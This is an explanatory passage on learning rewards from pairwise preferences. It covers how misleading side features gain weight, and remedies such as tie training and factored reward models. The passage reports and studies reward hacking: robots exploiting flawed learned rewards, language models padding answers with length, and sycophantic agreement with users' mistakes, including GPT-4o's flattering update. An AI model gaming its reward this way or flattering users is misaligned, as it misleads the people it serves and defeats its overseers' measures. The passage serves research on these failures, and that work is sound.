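The negative weight in the third row can arise when the side feature helps to correct an error in the relevant one. Suppose the file contains the patient's own rating of their recovery, which cheerful people inflate, and the warmth of a letter reflects only cheerfulness. Winners will not have warmer letters on average, but warmer letters will tend to accompany higher ratings. Subtracting some of the letter's warmth from the rating therefore makes the rating more accurate. A learner that maximised this reward would try to discourage warm letters, which is as useless to the patients as encouraging them.

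The fourth row shows the scan and the letter again. Both indicate G equally well, so they differ by the same amount between winners and losers and receive equal weight.

### When the weight should be zero

In the last row, both conditions hold, but the side feature still gets no weight because the two effects cancel. Moya and colleagues allow for this by saying that the weight is "generically" nonzero. If we picked the averages at random, the probability of an exact cancellation would be zero.

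But the averages are not random. They all come from the same judges, and one kind of judge always makes them cancel. Suppose a judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, using only the relevant feature, with weight k. For small differences, the judge's choices give

E[c] = (k/2) × E[c²]

E[s] = (k/2) × E[cs]

When we put these into the solution for w_s (with β = 1), the top of the fraction is

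E[c²] × (k/2) × E[cs] − E[cs] × (k/2) × E[c²] = 0

The last row of the table shows such a judge, with k = 0.2. Winners have more of the side feature, but only by the amount we would expect from its link with the relevant feature, so it adds no information. This conclusion doesn't depend on the straight-line approximation. As the number of comparisons grows, a reward model with the right formula and features recovers the judge's true weights, including the zero weight on the side feature.

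The theorem avoids this result because it takes the averages as given, wherever they came from, and does not assume such a judge. Moya and colleagues state that they do not need judges to follow Bradley–Terry. The theorem applies when the reward model has imperfect information about the relevant features or uses the wrong formula for them, so it does not establish that learning from comparisons always gives side features weight. In practice this condition is nearly always met, since no patient file shows exactly how well an operation went.

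A reward model's formula can be wrong even if its features are exact. Doctors may care a lot whether a patient lives for one year or two, and much less whether the patient lives for nine or ten. If the model can only add the same amount for every year, it will make systematic errors, and training can give weight to a side feature that correlates with those errors because this reduces them.

Even with an ideal judge, the reward model may put weight on a side feature for part of training. At the start, it assigns equal probability to both options in every comparison, so the first step changes each weight in proportion to E[c] or E[s]. In the last row of the table, the side feature would begin with half as much weight as the relevant one, and later steps would have to remove it. Moya and colleagues simulated a judge who used only the relevant features, with 10,000 comparisons and 15,000 training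 steps. The weights on the side features rose above their predicted values, then drifted down, but were still too high when training stopped. Stopping training early may therefore leave some weight that longer training would have removed.

Side features may also influence real judges directly. If people prefer the longer of two answers with the same content, a reward model that scores longer answers higher has learned their preference correctly. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that side features never change a judge's choice. That makes the result more worrying, because the problem arises even when judges ignore everything irrelevant.

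### More comparisons of the same kind

When the effects do not cancel, collecting more comparisons from the same source makes E[s] and E[cs] more precise but doesn't change their true values. Moya and colleagues therefore split the reward model's shortfall in a new setting into two parts:

shortfall = (best possible model − model with unlimited old data) + (model with unlimited old data − actual model)

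The second part shrinks as data accumulate, and the first stays the same.

The first part does harm only if the side feature behaves differently in the new setting. Otherwise, relying on the side feature continues to help. In the fourth row of the table, both features have a weight of 0.133 and an average difference of 0.1, so winners score higher than losers by 0.133 × 0.1 + 0.133 × 0.1 ≈ 0.027 on average. If winners in the new setting have 0.1 less of the side feature than losers, the difference in score becomes 0.133 × 0.1 − 0.133 × 0.1 = 0, and the better outcomes no longer score higher on average. A learner that acts on the reward may cause this change itself by producing the side feature without the goal.

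Moya and colleagues tested this on a small neural network, using simulated data much like the scan and the letter. A hidden quality determined the choices, and both the relevant features and the side features were noisy measurements of it. When they then reversed the link between the side features and quality, the network picked the better option only about 25% of the time, worse than chance. It did no better after training on 128,000 comparisons than after 2,000.

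This is good evidence that more data does not fix the problem, but it is little help in judging how bad the problem usually is. One of the side features was a much less noisy measure of quality than any of the relevant features, so training strongly favoured relying on it.

They also used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to choose between two hotels. The better hotel depended on things like price, distance and star rating. The descriptions also gave details that did not matter, such as the size of the lobby, the number of employees and the street number, and in training these went almost perfectly with quality. The model trained on 5,000 comparisons, all of them labelled by true quality:

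| Link between irrelevant details and quality | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Same as in training | 92.3% |
| Removed | 74.0% |
| Reversed | 64.2% |

Unlike the patient files, these descriptions contained the facts that decided which hotel was better. But the model had to find those facts and work out how much each one mattered to the traveller, and a small model will make mistakes at this. The size of the lobby was an easier clue. A relevant feature can therefore be noisy for a learner just because it is hard to work out, even when the text contains all the information needed.

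Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, are more optimistic about data. They took answers that already had scores for truthfulness and for following instructions, and defined the reward as a quarter of the first score plus three quarters of the second. They then varied how strongly the two scores correlated in training. The reward models saw the texts but not the scores:

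| Correlation in training | Accuracy with the same correlation | Accuracy with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The first row shows that pairs with a negative correlation were harder anyway, by about five points. The rest of the drop, from 64.5% to 57.8%, came from the correlation in training. Accuracy on familiar pairs fell by less than two points, so an ordinary test would hardly have revealed this effect. The correlation between the two scores is 0.63 in the original dataset, so the third row is close to what designers would get without intervening.

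Both features matter here, so neither is a side feature, but it is just as hard to learn from the judgements which of them led to the judge's approval. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar attribute the drop to too little data, because some training pairs still separated the two scores and unlimited data would contain enough of those pairs.

That would be right if the reward model could compute both scores exactly from the text, but it may not be able to. Whether an answer is true depends on facts outside it, and a model that lacks those facts can only estimate truthfulness noisily. If instruction-following is easier to detect and usually accompanies truthfulness, the model will give it some of the weight that belongs to truthfulness, however many pairs it is trained on. The experiment did not test whether much more data would close the gap.

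### Judges who write their own questions

So far, every judge has wanted the same thing. In practice, companies often collect comparisons from users who type a question, see two answers and choose one. The users' aims then affect both what they ask and how they judge:

question and answers ← judge's aims → choice

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe this as confounding by the judge's aims, and say earlier work on learning from preferences had not addressed it. In their example, medical experts and ordinary people use the same service. The experts ask about niche topics, so the answers they get are full of jargon, and they also like detailed answers more than other people do.

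Suppose that half of the users are experts. Given a choice between a technical answer and a plain one, experts choose the technical answer 80% of the time and other users 30% of the time, whatever the topic. If experts ask 90% of the niche questions, the technical answer wins

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%

of the comparisons on niche topics. On everyday topics, where experts ask only 10% of the questions, it wins 35%. A reward model that doesn't know who is asking will learn that niche questions call for jargon. But if the company showed niche questions to users at random, the technical answer would win only 55% of the time. A worried patient with a rare disease would prefer the plain answer 70% of the time, and the reward would favour the other one.

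In this example, the topic doesn't change what anyone wants, but it influences the reward because it indicates who is probably judging. Assigning questions to judges at random, as in a clinical trial, would in principle remove this confounding, although the reward would still average over people who want different things.

To measure the effect, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a public dataset in which some judges rated answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The first group had mostly written requests for help, and the second had written prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Other researchers had already added artificial labels that judged each pair of answers by the other aim. With these labels, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary how often the type of prompt matched the judge's aim, from half of the time, where there is no confounding, to always, as in the original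 data.

They compared three designs of reward model. All three knew the judge's aim, which is more than most companies know about their users:

- The basic design treated the aim as one more input alongside the text.
- The two-headed design first summarised the text without using the aim, then passed the summary to a separate scorer for each aim.
- The adversarial design also trained a second network to guess the aim from the summary, and penalised the summary whenever the guess was good. This was meant to remove traces of the type of question.

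When the question always matched the judge's aim in training, all three designs did well on new matching pairs. On pairs that did not match, such as a provocative prompt judged for helpfulness, all three scored just below 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. The training data included no judgements of answers to provocative prompts by judges who wanted help, much as the original CoinRun training included no levels with the coin away from the end.

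Every design became more accurate on mismatched pairs once training included some of them. The two-headed design did significantly better than the basic one, and the adversarial design did better still, especially when mismatched pairs were rare. The choice of design mattered only when the data included some cases in which the question did not reveal the aim.

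## What happens when a learner maximises such a reward?

A learner whose reward gives some weight to thank-you letters may never write one itself. Whether it does depends on how much effort it takes to write a warmer letter compared with performing a better operation.

### Twelve units of effort

The reward from the hospital's files is (M + S)/3, where M is the scan reading and S is the warmth of the letter. The learner has 12 units of effort to spend on each patient. Improving the patient's real condition G by 1 takes 4 units and raises both M and S by 1. Making the letter warmer by 1 without helping the patient takes 1 unit.

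| How the learner spends its effort | Real improvement | Rise in M | Rise in S | Rise in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the patient | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| All on the letter | 0 | 0 | 12 | 4 |

The second plan earns twice the reward and does the patient no good. (The first plan earns 2 for 3 units of real improvement because the reward treats part of every good reading as luck.)

Now let a unit of warmth cost c. Each unit of effort then earns 1/(3c) if the learner spends it on the letter, and (2/3)/4 = 1/6 if it treats the patient. These are equal when c = 2. Above that price the learner treats the patient, even though the reward still gives the letter exactly the same weight. More generally, if real improvement costs k and the two weights are w_M and w_S, the learner pursues the goal when

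c / k > w_S / (w_M + w_S)

The right-hand side is the letter's share of the total weight, here one half. If the scan's noise variance is 0.1 instead of 1, the share falls to about 0.09, and the learner treats the patient as long as the penalty for warmth exceeds 0.36. If the variance is 4, the penalty would have to exceed 3.2.

So a spurious weight misleads the learner only where it can easily change the feature. If the reward gave some weight to the patient's height, the learner couldn't change that height, although a learner that could choose its patients might still pick tall ones. The scan can mislead too, because M is also only a stand-in for G. A learner that could easily alter the scanner's readings would do that instead.

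The switch at c = 2 is all or nothing because the effort per unit is constant. In practice, each further unit usually takes more effort. If the first unit of warmth takes 0.5 units of effort, the second 1, the third 1.5 and every later one more than 2, the learner puts 3 units of effort into three units of warmth and the other 9 into the patient. The patient improves by 2.25 instead of 3, while the reward rises by 2.5 instead of 2.

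In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built a small simulated world with a side feature that the agent can easily change. The agent walks across a grid to a goal square, carrying a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. In runs where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water predicts success. But the water also settles if the agent stops anywhere else. Ordinary reward learning often rewarded stillness rather than reaching the goal. In a version with lava to cross, the average score over five runs was 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8. The scores varied this much because they depended mainly on which feature the reward model had learned.

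### A spoon behind the head

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) carried out the first systematic study of this problem in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They gave simulated robots three tasks: reaching a target with a jointed arm, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. Each task had a known true reward, which they used to pick the better run in each of 52,326 pairs, so the choices contained no human error. A neural network then learned a reward from these choices. One robot trained on the learned reward for a million steps, and another trained on the true reward.

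| Task | Accuracy of learned reward on new pairs | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The first robots behaved wrongly because the learned reward was higher for the wrong behaviour, not because they failed to maximise it. In the feeding task, they scored 277 on average under this reward, while the robots that fed the patient properly scored 124.

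In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded runs brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. Let x be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, with negative values behind it. The true reward depends on how close the spoon is, and the learned one came to depend on x itself. In simplified form:

| Position of the spoon | x | Closeness, −\|x\| | What the model learned, −x |
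|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front | 20 | −20 | −20 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | −20 | −20 | 20 |

The two rules agree in front of the face, so the comparisons did little to steer the model towards one over the other. The robot that maximised the second rule moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head and even behind it.

The spoon's position matters to feeding, so it is not strictly a side feature. This is an extremal failure because the model got the form of the relationship wrong and the error became serious only outside the usual range. The reaching task is closer to the thank-you letters. In its training data, the speed of the arm's joints correlated slightly with high reward, although speed had no part in the true reward, so the learned reward gave speed a small positive weight. The robot folded its arm and spun so fast that even this small weight added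 a lot to the learned reward.

When Tien and colleagues removed such irrelevant features from the reward model's input, the reaching robot did far better, and it did worse the more of those features they left in. This is strong evidence that the features caused the failure. In the feeding task, removing irrelevant features did not seem to help, as we would expect if a relevant feature caused the problem there.

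In another test, the reward model's input left out part of the goal, the food on the spoon. The model learned a reward that led the robot to bring the spoon close to the mouth and spill the food. The robot succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model's input included the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time even without information about the food, so the failures came from the learned reward rather than from the robot's own missing input.

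These are three simulated tasks with small networks, and each result is an average over three runs. The 52,326 comparisons probably covered only a few hundred different movements, since that is exactly the number of possible pairs among 324 runs.

### Why the tests gave no warning

A reward model's test accuracy is the share of new pairs it ranks correctly, and those pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs. If one recorded run in 10,000 puts the spoon behind the patient's head, about two pairs in 10,000 include such a run. A model that misjudges all of them loses only 0.02 percentage points of accuracy, but a robot that maximises that model's reward puts the spoon there every time.

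If the model ranked every possible pair of outcomes correctly, the outcome it rated highest would also be the best. A score of 97% on likely pairs does not guarantee this, because a learner that maximises the reward searches for the outcomes the model rates highest, including those it rates too highly.

Higher accuracy did not reliably mean better behaviour. In one comparison, Tien and colleagues found that reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse robots than models with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data. When they used judges who made random errors or skipped pairs in which both runs were bad, accuracy stayed high but the robots got much worse. The rewards learned from these judges were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect judges on situations in the training data, but further from it on the situations that the trained robots visited.

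In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study the same gap in language models, between the answers developers use to test a reward and the answers a model produces after training on it. For example, how strongly a reward depends on length can change from one set of answers to another. They prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can always show whether a correction to the reward helped or harmed the model trained on it, even if the testers know the true value of every answer in the set.

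*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a technical report on a language model from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes a reward model that favoured long answers. The company varied the lengths in the reward model's training data, added examples designed to expose its weaknesses, and changed its design. Despite these measures and tests done in advance, length often still misled the language model during training. The company therefore monitored length throughout training and readjusted the reward model whenever answers grew longer without getting better.

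### Longer and more agreeable answers

A language model can lengthen its answer, or agree with the user, far more easily than it can find out whether the user is right. We can make this precise, because training usually maximises

average reward − (1/t) × divergence from the original model

Here t measures the pressure to raise the reward. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. If the original model's answers have some property with probability p, giving every answer that property incurs a penalty of at least log(1/p)/t, which is smaller the more common the property already is. Suppose that on a hard question, the original model agrees with the user's mistake in one answer out of five and explains the mistake well in one out of a thousand. The minimum penalty is then 1.6/t for always agreeing and 6.9/t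 for always explaining well.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used length as a hypothetical example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model may score answers higher for being long, and a learner that maximises that score will write longer answers that are no better. They reported in a footnote seeing models produce very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

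Later evidence suggests this happens often. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) summarises an experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which the reward depended only on the length of the answer. Training on this reward reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary training on human judgements. This suggests that much of the measured improvement was a response to length, since people who compare answers also tend to favour long ones. It does not mean that length is most of what makes an answer good.

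In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B against a reward model, once normally and once with the reward scaled down for long answers. With the scaling, the model gained about as much reward but wrote far fewer tokens (words or parts of words), which means much of the length from normal training was unnecessary.

Models also write more when a program checks their answers, as in mathematics, but for a different reason. Writing out more steps can make a correct answer slightly more likely, so the extra length may be wasteful but still relevant to correctness.

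Reward hacking means raising the reward without achieving the goal. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), its most common form is exploiting writing style, especially length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) studies models' preferences for other features that are easy to produce, including bullet points, jargon, and vague answers that touch on everything without settling anything. If developers penalise length alone, a model may exploit another such feature instead, as in an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues where the model became overconfident.

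*Sycophancy* is the tendency to agree with what a user believes even when it is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a learned reward makes it more common. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(t × reward) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the original model agrees with the user's mistake with probability p, then

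change in agreement = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(t × reward) among agreeing and correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement increases whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. It hardly changes if p is close to 0, as when the model is confident of the facts.

Starting from 20% agreement, a difference of 1 in reward has these effects:

| Pressure t | Reward is 1 higher for agreeing | Reward is 1 lower for agreeing |
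|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 8% |
| 2 | 65% | 3% |
| 3 | 83% | 1% |

Only the average rewards of the two kinds of answer matter under light pressure, but a few extreme scores can matter more as the pressure grows heavy. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, and agreeing answers score 0 except for one in a hundred that scores 5. Agreeing answers then average 0.05, and at pressure t = 1 agreement falls from 20% to about 19%. At t = 2 it rises to 88%. Someone who checked the model early in training would have concluded that the reward discouraged sycophancy.

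Shapira and colleagues tested how often real rewards favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong belief, for example as a tentative suggestion. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

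They then increased the optimisation pressure with *best-of-N* selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Larger values of N made the chosen answers more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. The researchers had sorted the prompts using answers from a different model, so the test was not circular. However, the model wrote the 128 scored answers under instructions to agree or to correct, and its spontaneous answers might score differently.

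A model that had gone through reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its earlier version. The table suggests one possible reason, which applies even if the reward favours correction on most prompts. If the reward favours agreement on 35% of prompts and correction on the rest, always by 1, overall agreement rises from 20% to 25% at t = 2 and 30% at t = 3. This happens because agreement can fall by at most 20 percentage points where the reward favours correction, but can rise by up to 80 where it favours agreement.

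Unlike the hospital's doctors, who ignored the letters, people who judge answers may prefer the ones that agree with the user. They may also favour an answer because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when people judge answers to their own questions, as users of a chatbot do, but they did not test this.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it flattered them. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had limited sycophancy. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the episode, pre-release tests missed the problem. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but users had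 rated it well in trials, and OpenAI released it. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed.

### When the goal stalls and when it falls

Inflating a side feature may just waste effort, or it may leave things worse than before. Gao and colleagues measured the true effect of optimisation at a scale that would have been too expensive with human judges. A large reward model played the part of the humans and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models learned from these labels, and the researchers then optimised answers against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score. At first it rose, and then it fell. For best-of-N, the curve was approximately

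true score = d × (α − βd)

where d is the square root of the divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The score is highest at d = α/(2β), and by d = α/β it is back where it started. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but the same general shape.

Gao and colleagues point out that ordinary noise in the reward should only slow the improvement. They expected causal errors to have much the same effect, so they thought the fall came mainly from extremal errors. Length can produce either kind of error. If length merely accompanies informative answers, making answers longer brings no benefit, and progress stalls. If more detail helps up to a point, a reward model may learn that longer is always better and push answers past that point, lowering their quality. The experiment cannot show how much length contributed. If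 the large model also overvalued length, as reward models tend to, it would have counted padding as a real improvement.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) define the possible outcomes exactly. They write the reward as R = G + D, where G is the goal and D is the discrepancy between reward and goal. They model optimisation by keeping only cases where R is above a threshold m, then raising m as high as possible.

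| Form | What happens as m rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | R and G stay correlated among the remaining cases, and average G reaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation disappears, but average G still reaches its maximum |
| Weak | Average G stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Average G falls to its minimum |

Which form occurs depends largely on how often D takes extreme values. Letters that patients write themselves are a benign case, because G and temperament both follow bell curves. Among all letters, the correlation between warmth and G is 0.71. Among letters with warmth above 10, it is only about 0.13, so warmth is a poor guide to which of those patients did best. But their average G is about 5.1, and it would keep rising if the threshold were raised.

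El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give an example of the weak form. G is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and D is independent of G and exponentially distributed with an average of 0.2. Once m is above 1, every remaining case needs a large D, and the chance of one is proportional to e^(−5(m − G)). Raising m divides this chance by the same factor for every value of G, so the mix of G values stays the same. Average G rises from 0.5 to 0.81 and stays there, however high the reward goes.

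If extreme discrepancies are more common than this, average G can rise and then fall. With the same G and a D that exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + x)², average G rises from 0.5 to about 0.62, then falls to 0.57 when m is 2 and 0.52 when m is 10. It falls because a high reward by then almost always comes from a large discrepancy, which is as likely in a bad case as in a good one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang class this kind of decline as strong because R and G are now negatively correlated among the remaining cases. Under the later definitions it is weak because average G never falls below its starting value.

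In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong form, large discrepancies are common and occur mostly when G is low. In one version, average G is roughly 1/m² at a high threshold m, so raising the threshold from 10 to 100 reduces average G from about 0.01 to 0.0001. They note that predicting which form will occur in real applications would require knowing how common extreme errors are there.

The budget of 12 units creates a similar link between large discrepancies and low G, because effort spent on the letter cannot go to the patient. The division of effort with the highest reward has the lowest G. This meets the formal definition of the strong form, although the patient ends up no worse off than before.

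The patient does end up worse off if inflating the letter takes attention away from their care. Suppose each unit of warmth lowers G by 0.1. Spending all 12 units on the letter then lowers G, M and S by 1.2 each, so the reward rises by (12 − 1.2 − 1.2)/3 = 3.2 instead of 4. That is still more than the 2 from treating the patient. The learner would choose the letter as long as each unit of warmth lowered G by less than 0.25. At 0.25, the patient would lose as much as treatment would have gained them.

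## Can the misleading features be found and removed?

Records of past successes do not show which features are misleading, so every way of removing such features needs some further knowledge. The main remedies differ in what the designers must know or be able to do beforehand:

| Remedy | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Change the feature and see whether the goal changes | A suspect, a way to change it alone, and a measure of the goal |
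| Withhold the feature from the learner | A list of irrelevant features |
| Train on outcomes of equal value | Pairs of outcomes that are equally good |
| Separate relevant from irrelevant information inside the reward model | No list, but some rule for telling the two apart |
| Penalise the feature | The feature's name, and how much of its weight is undeserved |

### Changing one feature at a time

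Giving thank-you cards to a random half of the patients would show whether the cards cure anyone, but it would take many patients. If half of patients recovered without a card and the cards raised the cure rate by two percentage points, the hospital would need about 9,800 patients in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The hospital could test several features on the same patients by randomising each one separately, but only features it had thought of.

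Sometimes nobody can run the experiment. A hospital can't change a patient's height, and it can reduce extra heartbeats only with a treatment that may affect the heart in other ways. In other cases the experiment would be unethical. To find out how much intensive care helps pneumonia patients with asthma, a hospital could withhold it from a random half of them, but some of those patients would probably die.

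An easier experiment is to change the feature in the patient's file and measure the reward instead of the goal. Moya and colleagues reversed the side features in simulated data, left the relevant ones alone, and measured how much the model's score changed. In the hospital example, this would show that the reward depends on letters, but not whether it should. If the file also recorded how long each patient lived, changing that entry would probably change the reward too, as it should.

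### Leaving the feature out

Once designers know that a feature is irrelevant, they can hide it from the learner. When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant features from their reward model's input, the reaching robot did far better. But they could identify those features only because they had the formula for the true reward, and designers with such a formula would not need to learn a reward from comparisons.

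Without the formula, they may hide something that matters, as happened with the robot whose reward model could not see the food on the spoon. They may also leave in another side feature that then takes over. Suppose the hospital's files contain the scan M, the letter S and the warmth T of the patient's comments in a follow-up survey, where T is G plus independent noise of variance 1. The best estimate of G is then

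(M + S + T) / 4

If the hospital deletes the letters and retrains the reward model, the best estimate becomes (M + T)/3. The weight on the survey comments rises from 0.25 to 0.33 because they now partly replace the letters as evidence.

With text, designers often can't hide a misleading feature from the reward model. For example, the model needs the full text of an answer to score it, and that text also shows how long the answer is.

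### Training on ties

*Tie training*, which Moya and colleagues proposed after proving that learned rewards usually give side features some weight, requires a different kind of knowledge. The designers need pairs of outcomes that are equally good, but they do not have to say which features are irrelevant. The method has three steps:

1. Find two answers to the same question that are equally good but differ in other ways.
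2. Choose the "winner" by tossing a coin.
3. Add these pairs to the ordinary comparisons and train as usual.

Random labels may seem useless, but they do teach the model something. Suppose the model's rewards for two tied answers differ by m. Since each answer wins half the time, the average training penalty is

−½ × [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

The loss on a tied pair is 0.69 when the difference between the two rewards, m, is 0, 0.81 when m is 1 and 1.13 when m is 2, so training pushes the rewards together. If the answers really are equally good, only side features can be keeping the rewards apart, so the weights on those features have to shrink. Ordinary comparisons are still necessary, because ties alone cannot teach the model what makes one answer better than another.

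A small calculation shows how much the weights shrink. Let c and s again be the differences between winner and loser in a relevant feature and a side feature. Suppose both average 0.1, both have an average square of 1, and E[cs] = 0.5. With β = 1 and small differences in reward, ordinary training gives each feature a weight of 0.133. Now let ties make up a share q of the training pairs, and let t be the average squared difference in the side feature within them. The first of the two equations for the weights stays the same, and the second becomes

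w_c × E[cs] + w_s × (E[s²] + t × q/(1 − q)) = (2/β) × E[s]

The extra term makes it costly to give the side feature any weight:

| Share of ties, q | Difference within ties, t | Weight on relevant feature | Weight on side feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.158 | 0.085 |
| 30% | 5 | 0.183 | 0.035 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.191 | 0.017 |

The relevant feature recovers most of the weight it had lost to the side feature. Its weight would be 0.2 if the side feature had none. Ties work much better when the two answers differ a lot in the side feature, and a tie between equally long answers does not reduce the weight on length.

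Moya and colleagues prove that ties reduce reliance on side features, but only for rewards that are weighted sums of features, when differences in reward are small and a further stability condition holds. When there are several side features, they prove that a weighted total falls, but individual weights may not. They therefore also tested the method where the proof does not apply.

The small neural network had picked the better option only 25% of the time when the side features were reversed, however much training data it had. In one test, making ties a quarter of its training pairs raised this to about 70%. The ties made little difference when the training set was small, because the network then made too many other mistakes.

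The other test used the language model that had learned to choose hotels partly by irrelevant details such as the street number. The researchers made a new training set in which 30% of the examples were ties, meaning pairs of hotels of nearly equal quality. In each tie, they gave one hotel the most impressive details and the other the least impressive, and labelled the winner at random. For comparison, they also tried ties whose details still followed quality and therefore differed less between the two hotels.

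| Training data | Correct with the link as in training | Link removed | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With ties that differed less | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With ties that differed greatly | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The models with ties had more training data, but that alone doesn't explain the gain, because both kinds of tie added the same amount and one helped far more than the other when the link was reversed. Even a small share of ties helped substantially. In a separate set of runs, accuracy with the link reversed rose from 64.1% without ties to about 75.5% when ties made up a tenth of the data, and to 86.4% when they made up half.

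Oddly, the best model did better with the link reversed than with it removed, possibly because it still gave the details a small weight. Details that run exactly opposite to quality would then narrow every gap between hotels without changing which one came out ahead, whereas random details would sometimes change the ranking of two hotels that were close in quality.

In both tests, the researchers knew the true quality of every option, so they could tell which pairs were tied. Ordinary judges may misjudge which pairs are tied. Suppose a judge thinks that 100 extra words make up for one point less of quality, and calls such pairs ties. Training then makes the two answers' rewards equal, which gives 100 words the same weight as one point of quality. Ties can correct a reward model that gives length more weight than the judge does, but they will also teach it the judge's own bias toward long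 answers.

### Choosing which ties to use

Making and checking ties takes work, so it helps to know which ones are worth having. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, calculated how much a single tie changes the model. If d is the difference in side features between the two answers and m is the difference in reward, the tie pushes the weights on the side features down by an amount proportional to

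tanh(m/2) × d

where tanh is a curve that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. If the model already gives both answers the same reward, the push is zero.

The push is only part of a tie's effect, because all the other weights readjust, and a tie can even make the model rely more on side features. The researchers worked out a formula for the final effect. In a simulation with a linear model, it correctly predicted whether reliance would rise or fall for 99.8% of ties. But the formula requires an estimate of how every weight in the model would readjust, which takes a lot of compute for a language model.

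They therefore also propose the simpler rule of running the model on every tie and keeping those with the largest difference in reward (m). If differences in side features follow bell curves and vary among the ties in the same pattern as in ordinary data, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to m × tanh(m/2). A tie with m = 2 should then help about twelve times as much as one with m = 0.5.

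They tested the rule on a new version of the hotel task and on a task about emojis. In the emoji task, a language model learned from pairs of answers in which the safe one always won. The safe answer usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test. They made ties by copying a winning answer and changing only the irrelevant part, either swapping in another hotel's details or deleting the emojis.

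| Task | Correct with 500 random ties | Correct with the 500 ties the rule chose |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels, link reversed | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis, link reversed | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 chosen ties did better than 750 random ones. The simple rule also did about as well as the compute-heavy formula on hotels and better on emojis, so there seems to be little reason to use the formula.

However, these ties gave up one of the method's main advantages, because the researchers had to know which part of an answer was irrelevant in order to copy the answer and change only that part. The rule may also work less well on ties that come from judges. If a judge wrongly calls two answers equal and the model correctly prefers one of them, the difference in reward will be large, and the rule will tend to select that pair. Training on it would teach the model to ignore a real difference in quality.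 The experiments could not show this problem because their ties differed only in features that did not affect quality.

### Splitting the reward model in two

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid needing either a list of misleading features or a supply of ties. They point out that most earlier methods need someone to name the misleading features in advance, and that nobody can foresee everything a learner might exploit.

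A normal reward model turns a question and answer into a long list of numbers and calculates the reward from that list. Their design, CausalRM, first splits the information into two shorter lists, one meant for what causes people to prefer an answer and one for everything else, such as length or flattery. Four things happen during training:

- The model calculates the reward from the "causal" list alone, and learns to predict people's choices from it.
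- A penalty on the information in the causal list discourages the model from putting anything unnecessary there.
- A second predictor tries to guess people's choices from the other list. Whenever it succeeds, training changes the lists to make its task harder.
- The model must be able to rebuild the original numbers from the two lists together, so it can't simply throw information away.

Yang and colleagues trained versions of CausalRM for mathematics and for conversation, using Alibaba's Qwen models with about 7 billion parameters. They report that CausalRM predicted preferences more accurately than other reward models, produced better language models when used in reinforcement learning, and was less sensitive to length and sycophancy.

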